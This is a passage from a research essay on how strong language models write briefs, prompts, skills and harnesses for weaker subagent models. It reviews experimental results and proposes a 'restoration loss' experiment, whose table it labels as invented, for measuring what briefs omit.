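| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% |

On Enigmata, prompts by Opus 5 helped the reader barely more than prompts by the untrained 9-billion-parameter model. After training, the small model wrote more helpful prompts than both much stronger models on two benchmarks, though it was rewarded only for helping the reader solve puzzles, not for solving them itself. Skill at writing for a reader is therefore partly separate from skill at the task.

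The separation is only partial, because Opus 5 wrote by far the best prompts for PlanBench. Understanding the task well seems to have mattered more there than experience with the model receiving the prompt.

The trained writer was also better at revising existing prompts on Enigmata, although its training had not included revision. When each writer revised the same ten Enigmata prompts after seeing the reader use them, the trained writer's revisions gained 9.6 points, Sol's 2.8 and Opus's 2.0. On BBEH, the three were about equal, with gains of 4.2 to 4.7 points.

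### Knowing one reader well

During training, the trained writer got feedback on how thousands of prompts changed the accuracy of the reader, GPT-OSS-20B, while the stronger models, Sol and Opus, had only ten attempts to learn from. The trained writer's success could come more from learning what works for GPT-OSS-20B than from a general ability to write clear instructions.

Tests with other readers support this explanation. Singhal and colleagues showed the Enigmata writer ten attempts by each new reader and measured how the writer's prompts changed that reader's accuracy.

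| New reader | Average change (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | +1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −2.7 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | −3.4 |

The skill carried over to a larger model from the same family but hardly to any other model. This writer could not reliably help a new reader even when shown that reader's failures. The advantage over Sol also disappeared on logic problems that none of the writers had trained on, where GPT-OSS-20B scored 53.0% to 54.4% with the trained writers' prompts, 55.4% with Opus's and 59.6% with Sol's.

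Singhal and colleagues print one prompt that a trained writer produced for BBEH. It forbids guessing and words such as "probably", and tells the model reading it to trace every step, check its answer and not reduce its effort. It contains almost no advice on solving particular types of problem. GPT-OSS-20B was running at low reasoning effort, so it may have most needed to be told to keep working. Haiku 4.5 had a large reasoning budget in these tests, which may be why the Enigmata writer's prompts didn't help it.

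A strong writer could easily overlook an instruction like that, since it rarely gives up early itself. This would be an example of the curse of knowledge, but a single prompt is weak evidence for it. The strong writers could also see the reader's reasoning, so they could have noticed the problem. Their instructions didn't include the reader's name or size, and they might have written differently if they had known it was a small model.

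PlanBench offers evidence that strong models can adapt to a weak reader. In an earlier version of the task, any valid plan counted, however long. In many of their prompts, Sol and Opus told the reader to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, which always works and requires very little planning. The small trained writer never found this procedure. For the date bug, a strong writer could similarly tell a subagent to edit only the code below the function's first line, instead of explaining what a stable API allows.

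PlanBench also tested whether writers pass on information, because the reader got the rules about moving blocks only if the writer included them in the prompt. Opus's prompts raised accuracy from 5% to 58%, so it's unlikely that many of them left the rules out. However, the instructions had warned all the writers that the reader would receive only their prompt and the question. Srivastava and colleagues' orchestrators, which sometimes lost the name `file_data`, had only general advice to include relevant context. A specific warning about what the subagent can't see might prevent some of those losses.

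### How much the feedback itself contributes

All the writers in Singhal and colleagues' comparison saw the reader's attempts, so we can't tell from it how much worse the writers would have done without them. The chess study allows a rough comparison because two of its methods had Gemini propose instructions from different feedback. COPRO used only each prompt's score, while GEPA also used descriptions of the reader's mistakes, such as an illegal move or a legal one that missed the tactic.

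GEPA gave a higher average than COPRO for six of the eight readers. Jev reached 9.3% with GEPA and 7.7% with COPRO, and DeepSeek reached 16.3% and 14.8%. Flash Lite was the main exception, with 27.0% under GEPA and 29.1% under COPRO. The descriptions probably helped a little, but they may not account for the whole difference, because the two methods also search for prompts differently.

More feedback can improve the same model's prompts. Sol's prompts for PlanBench scored 43.5% when Sol saw ten attempts. Two automatic tools that also used Sol, but could test many versions on hundreds of questions, reached 50.8% and 51.5%. On the unfamiliar logic problems, one tool raised the score from 59.6% to 65.5%, while the other did slightly worse than Sol alone. Part of the improvement came from choosing the best of many prompts, which an orchestrator writing a single brief can't do.

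A writer benefits much less from seeing the results of its own prompt once more. When Singhal and colleagues had each writer revise its own prompts after a fresh set of attempts, almost all the gains were below three points, but the untrained model gained about nine on PlanBench, where its first prompts had been poor. Revision may help less because a writer that misread the reader's problem the first time can misread it again.

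Feedback can even make a prompt worse if it consists only of failures. Shi, Chen and colleagues argue in *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) that writers tend to overcorrect, changing instructions that had worked and adding rules that fit only the failed cases. Their method shows the writer three successes alongside three failures and rejects any revision that doesn't raise accuracy on separate questions. After five rejections in a row, the writer has to shorten the prompt and replace its narrow rules with more general ones.

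This method averaged 94.1% on five difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 89.4% for the best of the four rival methods. It needed fewer than 80 candidate prompts, while the others typically needed over 300. The model reading the prompts was DeepSeek-V3, which is large, so the results may not hold for small models. In delegation, the danger is that after one subagent renames the argument `tz`, an orchestrator adds a rule about `tz` to every later brief. A rule against renaming any argument would be more useful.

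### Moving the work into code

A strong model can also make a task easier by building software, called a harness, around the weaker model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini to answer questions about what characters in short stories believe or want. Each builder could test its harness on 195 questions with answers and study the errors. They then ran each finished harness on the full set of 3,900 questions.

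With a simple prompt and no harness, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% across the four sets of questions. All 57 harnesses raised its score. It averaged 76.3% with harnesses and reached 91.2% with the best one, which GPT-5.5 built.

Instructions written by a strong model may explain only part of the jump from 48.8% to 91.2%, because in the best run code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions and left only the rest to GPT-5.4-mini. In another run, a harness by Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.9% without leaving any questions to GPT-5.4-mini. Across the runs with the necessary records, the share of questions answered by code correlated with accuracy at 0.72. Qian and colleagues had asked the builders to reduce the reader's cognitive load, which may have encouraged them to answer questions with code.

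Code accounts for only part of the harnesses' accuracy. A harness written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 87.0% with code answering 46% of the questions. The builders also sorted questions by type, extracted the relevant facts and handled wording such as "least likely" separately. Every harness enforced a fixed answer format, which may have mattered a lot, since GPT-5.4-mini had scored only 50% and 41% on two sets of two-choice questions, no better than guessing. Harnesses that made it reason step by step averaged only slightly higher than those that didn't (76.5% versus 75.8%).

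A builder could help a reader that was just as strong. When GPT-5.4-mini built the harness for itself, its accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points, depending on the programming tool it used. The best builders added much more, and Opus 4.7's harnesses improved when it had more time to reason. But much of the benefit evidently came from studying the errors and organising the task, which a model can do for another model of equal strength.

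Harnesses sometimes lowered a stronger reader's score. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.1% without a harness and averaged 87.1% with one, but nearly all of that gain came from one set of questions that simple rules could answer. In nine of the 20 combinations of builder and question set, the model did worse with a harness.

For an orchestrator, the equivalent of a harness is a check or script that does part of the subagent's job. For example, the orchestrator could write a test that fails if any argument name changes. The subagent would then discover the rule when it ran the test, even if the brief never mentioned it. The test would have to match what the user needs, since a badly chosen one can reject good work, as happened with many of the programs in Jain's experiment. The orchestrator can also write the test only if it realises that the rule needs enforcing.

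### Too little, too much or the wrong content

When these prompts fail, it seems to be more often because their content doesn't suit the model reading them than because they are too short or too long. FIPO's elaborate prompts usually helped small models, which suggests that excessive length isn't a general problem. In chess, a short prompt produced the largest gain for the model it was written for but harmed most of the others. Singhal and colleagues' small model wrote better prompts than stronger models did after it learned what changed one particular model's behaviour.

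A prompt with the wrong content is often missing something too. It can have ten sentences on things the weaker model would do anyway and leave out the one instruction it needs. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that prompts often contain such unnecessary instructions. A stronger model that misjudges the weaker one could therefore write a long prompt that is still underspecified. Counting words wouldn't reveal the problem, and asking the stronger model for more detail might only add more unnecessary instructions.

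This supports part of premise 3, since better information about the reader led to better prompts. It gives less support to the idea that strength itself causes the misjudgment. Sol and Opus wrote better prompts than the untrained small model on all three benchmarks, and the strongest builders generally made the best harnesses. Strong models seem to write fairly well for weaker ones by default, but a writer who knows the reader can do noticeably better.

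### Which gaps feedback and questions can close

Feedback from past attempts works best for capability gaps, because a reader's habits recur from task to task. In the earlier example, the small model renamed arguments in 60 of 100 attempts. Ten comparable attempts would almost certainly show the mistake, and a developer could add a rule against it to the subagent's standing instructions. But if the reader makes an error only one time in 20, there is a 60% chance that it won't appear in ten attempts.

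This kind of feedback also depends on knowing which attempts failed. The writers in Singhal and colleagues' work saw the correct answers, but an orchestrator often can't tell whether a subagent's repair is right. Tests and users' later corrections could reveal some of the failures.

Seeing a subagent's past attempts does little to help an orchestrator notice what information its brief lacks. It won't learn from watching a small model repair other programs that its next brief should mention UTC. The subagent could help by asking, if it notices that it doesn't know how the program stores dates. Even in Claude Code, where a subagent can't question the user directly, it could end its report with a question, and the orchestrator could resume it with the answer.

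None of the experiments in this section let the reader ask questions, so it is uncertain how much asking would help with prompts of this kind. The two-probability model shows what the benefit would depend on. We can apply it to the earlier weak reader, which usually guesses three of its four unstated requirements but rarely the last, assuming it obeys an answer as reliably as a stated requirement.

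| What the reader asks about | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| The three requirements it would usually guess | 6% |
| The difficult one, half the time | 28% |
| The difficult one, every time | 51% |

A question helps only if it concerns something the reader would otherwise get wrong, and the models in Bila and colleagues' block-building game were poor at judging when to ask. A weak model may be worst at asking about its own capability gaps, because it doesn't recognise that there is anything to ask. For example, a subagent that believes a stable API allows new argument names will rename `tz` without asking.

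A subagent should also ask its questions before it starts editing, because Laban and colleagues found that models often keep an early solution when new information contradicts it. An orchestrator could require this by first asking the subagent for a short plan listing its assumptions and intended changes. The plan might show that the subagent assumes the stored dates are in local time, or intends to rename an argument, even if it would never have thought to ask about either.

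## How to measure omissions in briefs

Success rates alone can't show whether strong models write underspecified briefs for weaker models. A better test is to give the same briefs to a strong and a weak model, then add the omitted material and measure how much each model improves.

### Two writers, two readers and a restored brief

The experiment needs a strong and a weak writer and a strong and a weak reader. It has five steps:

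1. Researchers collect tasks and list each task's requirements in advance. For the date bug, the list would include the UTC convention and the rule against renaming arguments.
2. One agent investigates each task, and the researchers save everything it saw. Both writers get this record and write one brief per task, without knowing who will read it.
3. Both readers attempt the task from each brief, with the same tools and a fresh context.
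4. The researchers add one sentence to the brief for each requirement that the writer knew and left out. They change nothing else.
5. Both readers attempt the task again from the restored brief, without seeing their earlier attempts.

The restoration loss, L, measures what the omissions cost a given reader:

L(writer, reader) = success with the material restored − success without it

The table gives invented results.

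| Writer | Reader | Original brief | Restored brief | L (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 82% | 84% | 2 |
| Strong | Weak | 50% | 66% | 16 |
| Weak | Strong | 74% | 78% | 4 |
| Weak | Weak | 52% | 58% | 6 |

With the strong writer, the weak reader loses 16 points to omissions and the strong reader loses 2, a difference of 14. With the weak writer, the losses are 6 and 4, a difference of 2. The weak reader's extra loss is therefore 12 points larger when the writer is strong.

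This effect would not be visible from the original briefs alone, because the weak reader does about equally well with either writer (50% and 52%). The restored briefs show that the strong writer had more useful information for the weak reader but left more of it out.

Percentage-point gains can mislead when readers start from different levels, since a reader at 82% can't gain more than 18 points. It helps to check what share of each reader's failures the restored material fixes. With the strong writer's briefs, it fixes 11% of the strong reader's failures and 32% of the weak reader's. With the weak writer's briefs, the shares are 15% and 12.5%, so the weak reader still benefits more than the strong reader only when the strong writer wrote the brief.

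The experiment also has to be large. With 100 independent runs for each of the eight percentages in the table, chance alone would typically shift the 12-point result by about 13 points. A 12-point result would need about 430 runs per percentage to be statistically significant. Using the same tasks throughout should reduce that number, because differences in task difficulty partly cancel out.

### Experiments with several writers and readers

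In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote skills, which are instructions for new tasks, for six readers in five fields, for a total of 150 pairings. Each writer based its skills on records of the reader's own attempts. The skills helped in 75% of pairings and hurt in most of the rest.

Stronger models didn't consistently write better skills. On spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 scored highest of the six models when working without a skill, but its skills gave the models that read them the smallest average gain, 1.7 points. Skills written by the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the largest, 5.9 points.

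If strong writers omit more of what weak readers need, GPT-5.4's skills should favour a strong reader over a weak one more than GPT-5.4-mini's skills do. With GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B as the readers, this was true in two of the five fields. However, the writers had seen each reader's mistakes and wrote a separate skill for each reader, so they could correct for what it lacked, which an orchestrator writing its first brief cannot do.

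Two other studies found that strong models can make good use of what weak models write. In *WikiSkill* (2026), skills developed by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its own score on document questions from 30.2% to 28.5%, but raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score from 42.1% to 52.9%. In *Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks in Patent Understanding* (2025), smaller and larger models wrote questions for readers with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger readers handled smaller models' questions well, but larger models' questions often confused smaller readers.

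We would expect that asymmetry if strong models overestimate weaker ones. But a question can confuse a small model because it omits something or because it is too hard, and only restoring the missing material could show which is the cause.

### Restoring what a brief omits

In a restoration test, Sun and colleagues added missing parts back to weakened office hand-offs. In a stricter version, they replayed the same 64 hand-offs in every condition. The share of runs in which the reader recognised the restriction rose from 6.2% to 99.2% when they restored all four parts.

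They also restored three parts at a time. Recognition fell to 40.6% without the statement that the action must stop, but stayed above 90% when any other part was missing. Similarly, restoring the UTC convention and the rule about argument names, separately and together, could show which omission matters in the date brief.

In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing the loss for strong and weak readers. They started with published skills that worked well for GPT-5.4 and suspected that the model was supplying steps missing from the skills. In one spreadsheet task, for example, GPT-4.1-mini treated its work as checked once the workbook recalculated without errors, and never reopened the file to look at the cells it had edited.

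To find such steps, they ran a strong and a weak model on the same tasks with the same skill. A model turned both runs into lists of steps, another compared the lists, and a third added general instructions to the skill. They repeated this for up to six rounds and then tested the revised skill on 200 new spreadsheet tasks. The table gives the success rates.

| Reader | Original skill | Revised for GPT-4.1-mini | Revised for GPT-5.4-mini |
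|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (strong) | 67.5% | 76.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (weak) | 25.5% | 48.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini (weak) | 39.5% | – | 51.5% |

The revision for GPT-4.1-mini raised its score by 23 points and GPT-5.4's by 9, so the weak reader had lost 14 more points to the omissions. The revision for GPT-5.4-mini helped the strong reader slightly more than the weak one (13.8 points against 12). Even the first gap nearly disappears when measured by the share of failures fixed, which was 31% for GPT-4.1-mini and 28% for GPT-5.4. Making hidden steps explicit clearly helps, but these results don't show that it helps weak readers more than strong ones.

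They also can't show whether a strong writer causes the problem. The spreadsheet skill was Anthropic's own, and Lan and colleagues didn't compare it with a skill by a weaker writer. Besides restoring omissions, their revisions corrected wrong techniques and reordered steps.

### Checking whether the writer held the fact

To check premise 2, researchers can look for each missing fact in the record that both writers received. A writer might still have missed a fact in a long record, so researchers should also ask the writer about it in a separate call ("How does this program store dates?").

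For inferences, the writer can carry out the task itself several times. It holds a requirement if it almost always meets it.

Each requirement then gets a label.

| In the brief? | Did the writer hold it? | Did the reader meet it? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Possible harmful omission |
| No | Yes | Yes | Omission the reader filled |
| No | No | Yes or no | Gap in the writer's knowledge |
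| Yes | Yes | No | Reader's error |

These labels extend the three that Srivastava and colleagues used for missing field names. The restored brief should include every omitted detail the writer had, even those the reader filled in, because the reader may have succeeded by luck. A requirement that appears only as a weak suggestion needs its own label.

People should check the labels. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 proposed reasons why some skills worked and others didn't. Two researchers then reviewed the evidence to distinguish between missing requirements, requirements the agent had ignored, and help the agent had supplied itself.

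Programs can do much of the measuring if the information comes in separate pieces. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave 33 models 110 scenarios, each with a list of subagent roles, a set of facts and instructions, and a hidden key stating which role needed which pieces. A model passed if it gave every role all the pieces that role needed and no others. GPT-5.5 passed 62.0% of the time, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol 35.7%, and the average model 17.2%.

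Models did each scenario twice, once by matching pieces of information to roles and once by writing the prompts. This separates knowing what a role needs from acting on it. Claude Fable 5 passed 38.6% of the matching tasks but only 24.1% of the writing tasks, while GPT-5.5 did better at writing (68.6%) than at matching (55.5%).

Many failures came from including too much. In the matching tasks, models assigned an average of 2.2 unneeded pieces per scenario. They also left out shared background for 12% to 45% of the roles that needed it, depending on the role and the team's structure. The study never ran the subagents, so it can't show which of these mistakes would have mattered. It also used the same answer key for every reader, so it provides no evidence about capability gaps.

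### Did the writer misjudge its reader?

A real difference of 12 points would support premises 1, 2 and 4, but not premise 3. The strong writer might have left out details to save words, or it might have written as if for another strong model, which would be reasonable if nobody told it the reader was weaker. Three further tests can help tell these explanations apart.

To test whether writers change a brief when they know who will read it, researchers can ask for the same brief three times, once without naming a reader, once for a strong reader and once for a weak one. They should compare the versions by how many of the listed requirements each states, not by length.

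A writer could infer a good deal from the reader's name alone. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), Claude picked the higher-scoring of two AI systems in 81.7% of pairs when it saw only their names, almost as often as when it saw full descriptions. Models did worse with systems released after their training data ended, so the experiment should include a version that describes the reader. A correct ranking also doesn't show which mistakes a reader makes.

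**Does the change help?** In the invented example, the weak reader scores 50% with the original brief and 66% with the omissions restored. If it scores 62% when the writer knows which model will read the brief, the writer has recovered 12 of the 16 lost points. If the writer's new brief is longer but raises the score only to 51%, the writer has added the wrong things.

*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small predictor trained to estimate how often a given reader would misunderstand a message. Identifying the reader to the predictor cut its calibration error by 68%. When a model rewrote messages using the predictor's guidance, misunderstandings fell by 44%, but mostly through a repair that helped every reader, so the benefit of knowing the reader was clearer for predictions than for messages.

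Other evidence suggests that adapting to a reader helps more when the writer has seen that reader at work. In *SkillRevise* (2026), four models used either a skill produced for GPT-5.5 or one revised for them from records of attempts. Out of 57 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 8 more with its revised skill than with GPT-5.5's, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, the weakest of the four without a skill, solved 15 more. The revisions drew on several rounds of feedback as well as knowledge of who the reader was, so a fair test would change only the reader's description.

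Demanding a complete brief may not be enough. Jiang and colleagues told their planners that the executor should need "ZERO judgment calls" and that each step must give the exact tool and arguments. The larger planner's plans still lowered the small executor's accuracy on financial questions. The instruction didn't cover what is hard for a small executor.

To test whether the writer's forecast is too high, the experimenter asks it in a separate call, after it finishes the brief, how likely the named reader is to succeed with it. The bias is the average forecast minus the actual success rate. The forecast comes second because asking for it first might improve the brief. Zhang found that models can answer correctly about what a character knows and still ignore it when they write.

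A forecast that is too high doesn't prove a curse of knowledge, because models are often too optimistic about themselves too. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their own chance of success before starting command-line tasks. Every model was overconfident, by 13 to 38 points on one benchmark and by 15 to 41 on a harder one.

An evaluation should therefore compare the strong writer's forecast errors for the two readers. Suppose the writer forecasts that the strong reader will succeed 88% of the time and the weak reader 75%, but they actually succeed 82% and 50% of the time. The writer overestimates the strong reader by 6 percentage points and the weak reader by 25, so 19 points of the 25-point error are specific to the weak reader.

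A further comparison directly tests whether knowledge causes the error. Two instances of the writer's model forecast the same reader's success with the same brief, but only one has seen the full record of the task. If the informed instance forecasts higher and is less accurate, its extra knowledge is the likely cause. Camerer and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with their students.

In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 overestimated learners' chance of getting the next step right by 32.5 points, and by 46.8 points when it had more context. This is only a hint of what might happen with briefs, because the extra context may have increased the error for other reasons, and predicting learners' steps is different from predicting how a model will use a brief.

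The table shows how the tests would work together if the strong writer's original briefs had harmed the weak reader.

| When told the reader is weak, the writer | Its forecast is | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the right requirements | About right | It had assumed a stronger reader |
| Changes little | Too high | It misjudges the weak reader |
| Adds the wrong material | Too high | It knows the reader is weak but not what it lacks |
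| Changes little | About right | It is saving words or not acting on its estimate |

A more generous length allowance could separate the two explanations in the last row.

### Controls for other explanations

A strong model that investigates a task itself before writing a brief may discover more than a weak one, and so have more to leave out. Giving both writers the same record prevents this, provided that it fits in the weaker model's context. Li and colleagues used a similar control for readers in their benchmark of unfinished work, having them all take over from the same history at the same point.

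Readers with tools can also find missing facts themselves, so an omission may cause a long search without lowering the success rate. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), agents took over interrupted coding tasks from 181 points. Those that got only the repository's current state often used many more steps and tokens to rediscover what the previous agent had learned. The experiment should therefore record tokens and steps as well as success.

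**Length.** Restoring omitted details makes a brief longer, and length can affect models unpredictably. *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models with the same household-task advice at three levels of detail. The 4-billion-parameter model did best with moderate detail and the two largest with the most detail, but the 8-billion-parameter model did best with no advice.

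A dummy restoration controls for length by adding the same number of true sentences that the reader doesn't need. Researchers can then subtract its effect from L. Comparing the restored brief with an ordinary revision would also help. In tests by Lan and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini gained 23 points from their own method and 11 from a rival method that used only the weak model's failures. GPT-5.4-mini gained 12 and 10.5 points, respectively. Much of the benefit may therefore come from any competent revision.

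A reader might understand a writer from its own model family better because they had similar training. The experiment should include strong and weak models from at least two families and compare pairings within and across families. In Huang and colleagues' 150 pairings, skills from the reader's own family raised scores by an average of 2.4 points and skills from other families by 2.3, so this effect may be small.

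If the weak reader can't do a task even with a full brief, restoring what the brief left out will make no difference, and we would wrongly conclude from L that nothing was missing. On questions about US Treasury documents, GPT-4.1-mini scored 18.6% with Lan and colleagues' revised skill and 17.1% with no skill, while GPT-5.4 scored 57.1% with the original skill.

Researchers should first give the weaker model a complete brief for each task and keep only the tasks it sometimes solves, much as Pu and colleagues did with their reference agents. The screening runs must be separate from the measured ones, or lucky successes during screening will make restored briefs look worse than they are.

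It also helps to have the reader identify the intended task in a separate call. Yang and colleagues had readers choose between the intended task, a similar one and "none of these". A reader that picks the right task and still fails probably failed for a different reason than one that misread the brief. However, the options may give hints, and a reader can identify the task without knowing an unstated rule.

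Model judges can be biased, so tests and programs should score the work wherever possible. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to read two skills for the same reader and pick the more useful one. It was right 46.4% of the time, no better than guessing. When the skills' effects differed by at least five points, it was right only 15.8% of the time, so it tended to prefer the worse skill.

The judge's accuracy rose to 73.8% when it had to look for specific causes of failure, concrete actions and warnings about risky steps. That figure probably overstates its accuracy, because the researchers had derived these criteria from the same collection of skills. If a judge is unavoidable, it shouldn't know which model wrote the brief, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

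**Restored text can give away the answer.** "Do not rename arguments" only restores a requirement, while "change line 40 to use local time" does part of the job. In *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026), one model wrote messages to help a small model with maths problems. Most of the prompts forbade the writer to solve the problem, calculate anything or imply even an intermediate result. One of these prompts still produced significant gains, both when the writer came from the small model's family and when it came from another.

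The restored sentences should follow similar rules, and someone who doesn't know the expected result should check them. Researchers can also give the reader only the restored sentences. If the reader often completes the task from these alone, the sentences contain too much of the solution.

### Combinations that remain untested

The table compares how much of the design the most relevant studies cover.

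| Study | Writers | Readers | Omitted material restored? | Writer informed about the reader? | Writer's forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Strong and weak | Strong and weak | No | Saw its past attempts | No |
| *PerspectiveGap* | Strong and weak | None | No | Only its role | No |
| Lan and colleagues | One skill per test | Strong and weak | Partly | Reviser saw its attempts | No |
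| Sun and colleagues (office hand-offs) | Several | Two set-ups | Yes | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | One rewriter | Several | No | Yes | By a separate predictor |

None of these studies restores what was left out of briefs by both strong and weak writers, so nobody has yet measured the equivalent of the example's 12-point figure. Lan and colleagues' results resemble the strong-writer half of the table, but the weak-writer half is still missing.

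None of the studies in the table includes a forecast test either, which would ask a writer to predict how a named reader will do with the brief it has just written, and then run that reader. *Generalized Correctness Models* had five models predict whether each of five models would answer questions correctly, and found that they were not consistently better at predicting themselves. It did not test predictions about briefs.

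Researchers could begin with existing briefs from Srivastava and colleagues' builds. The briefs lacked the field name `file_data` in four builds by Claude Opus 4.8 and seven by Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving these briefs to a strong and a weak subagent, with and without the name, would produce results for all eight combinations of brief writer, subagent and brief version. Eleven builds are too few to settle the question, and a missing field name tests only an information gap. Testing a capability gap would require tasks with rules like the one about argument names.
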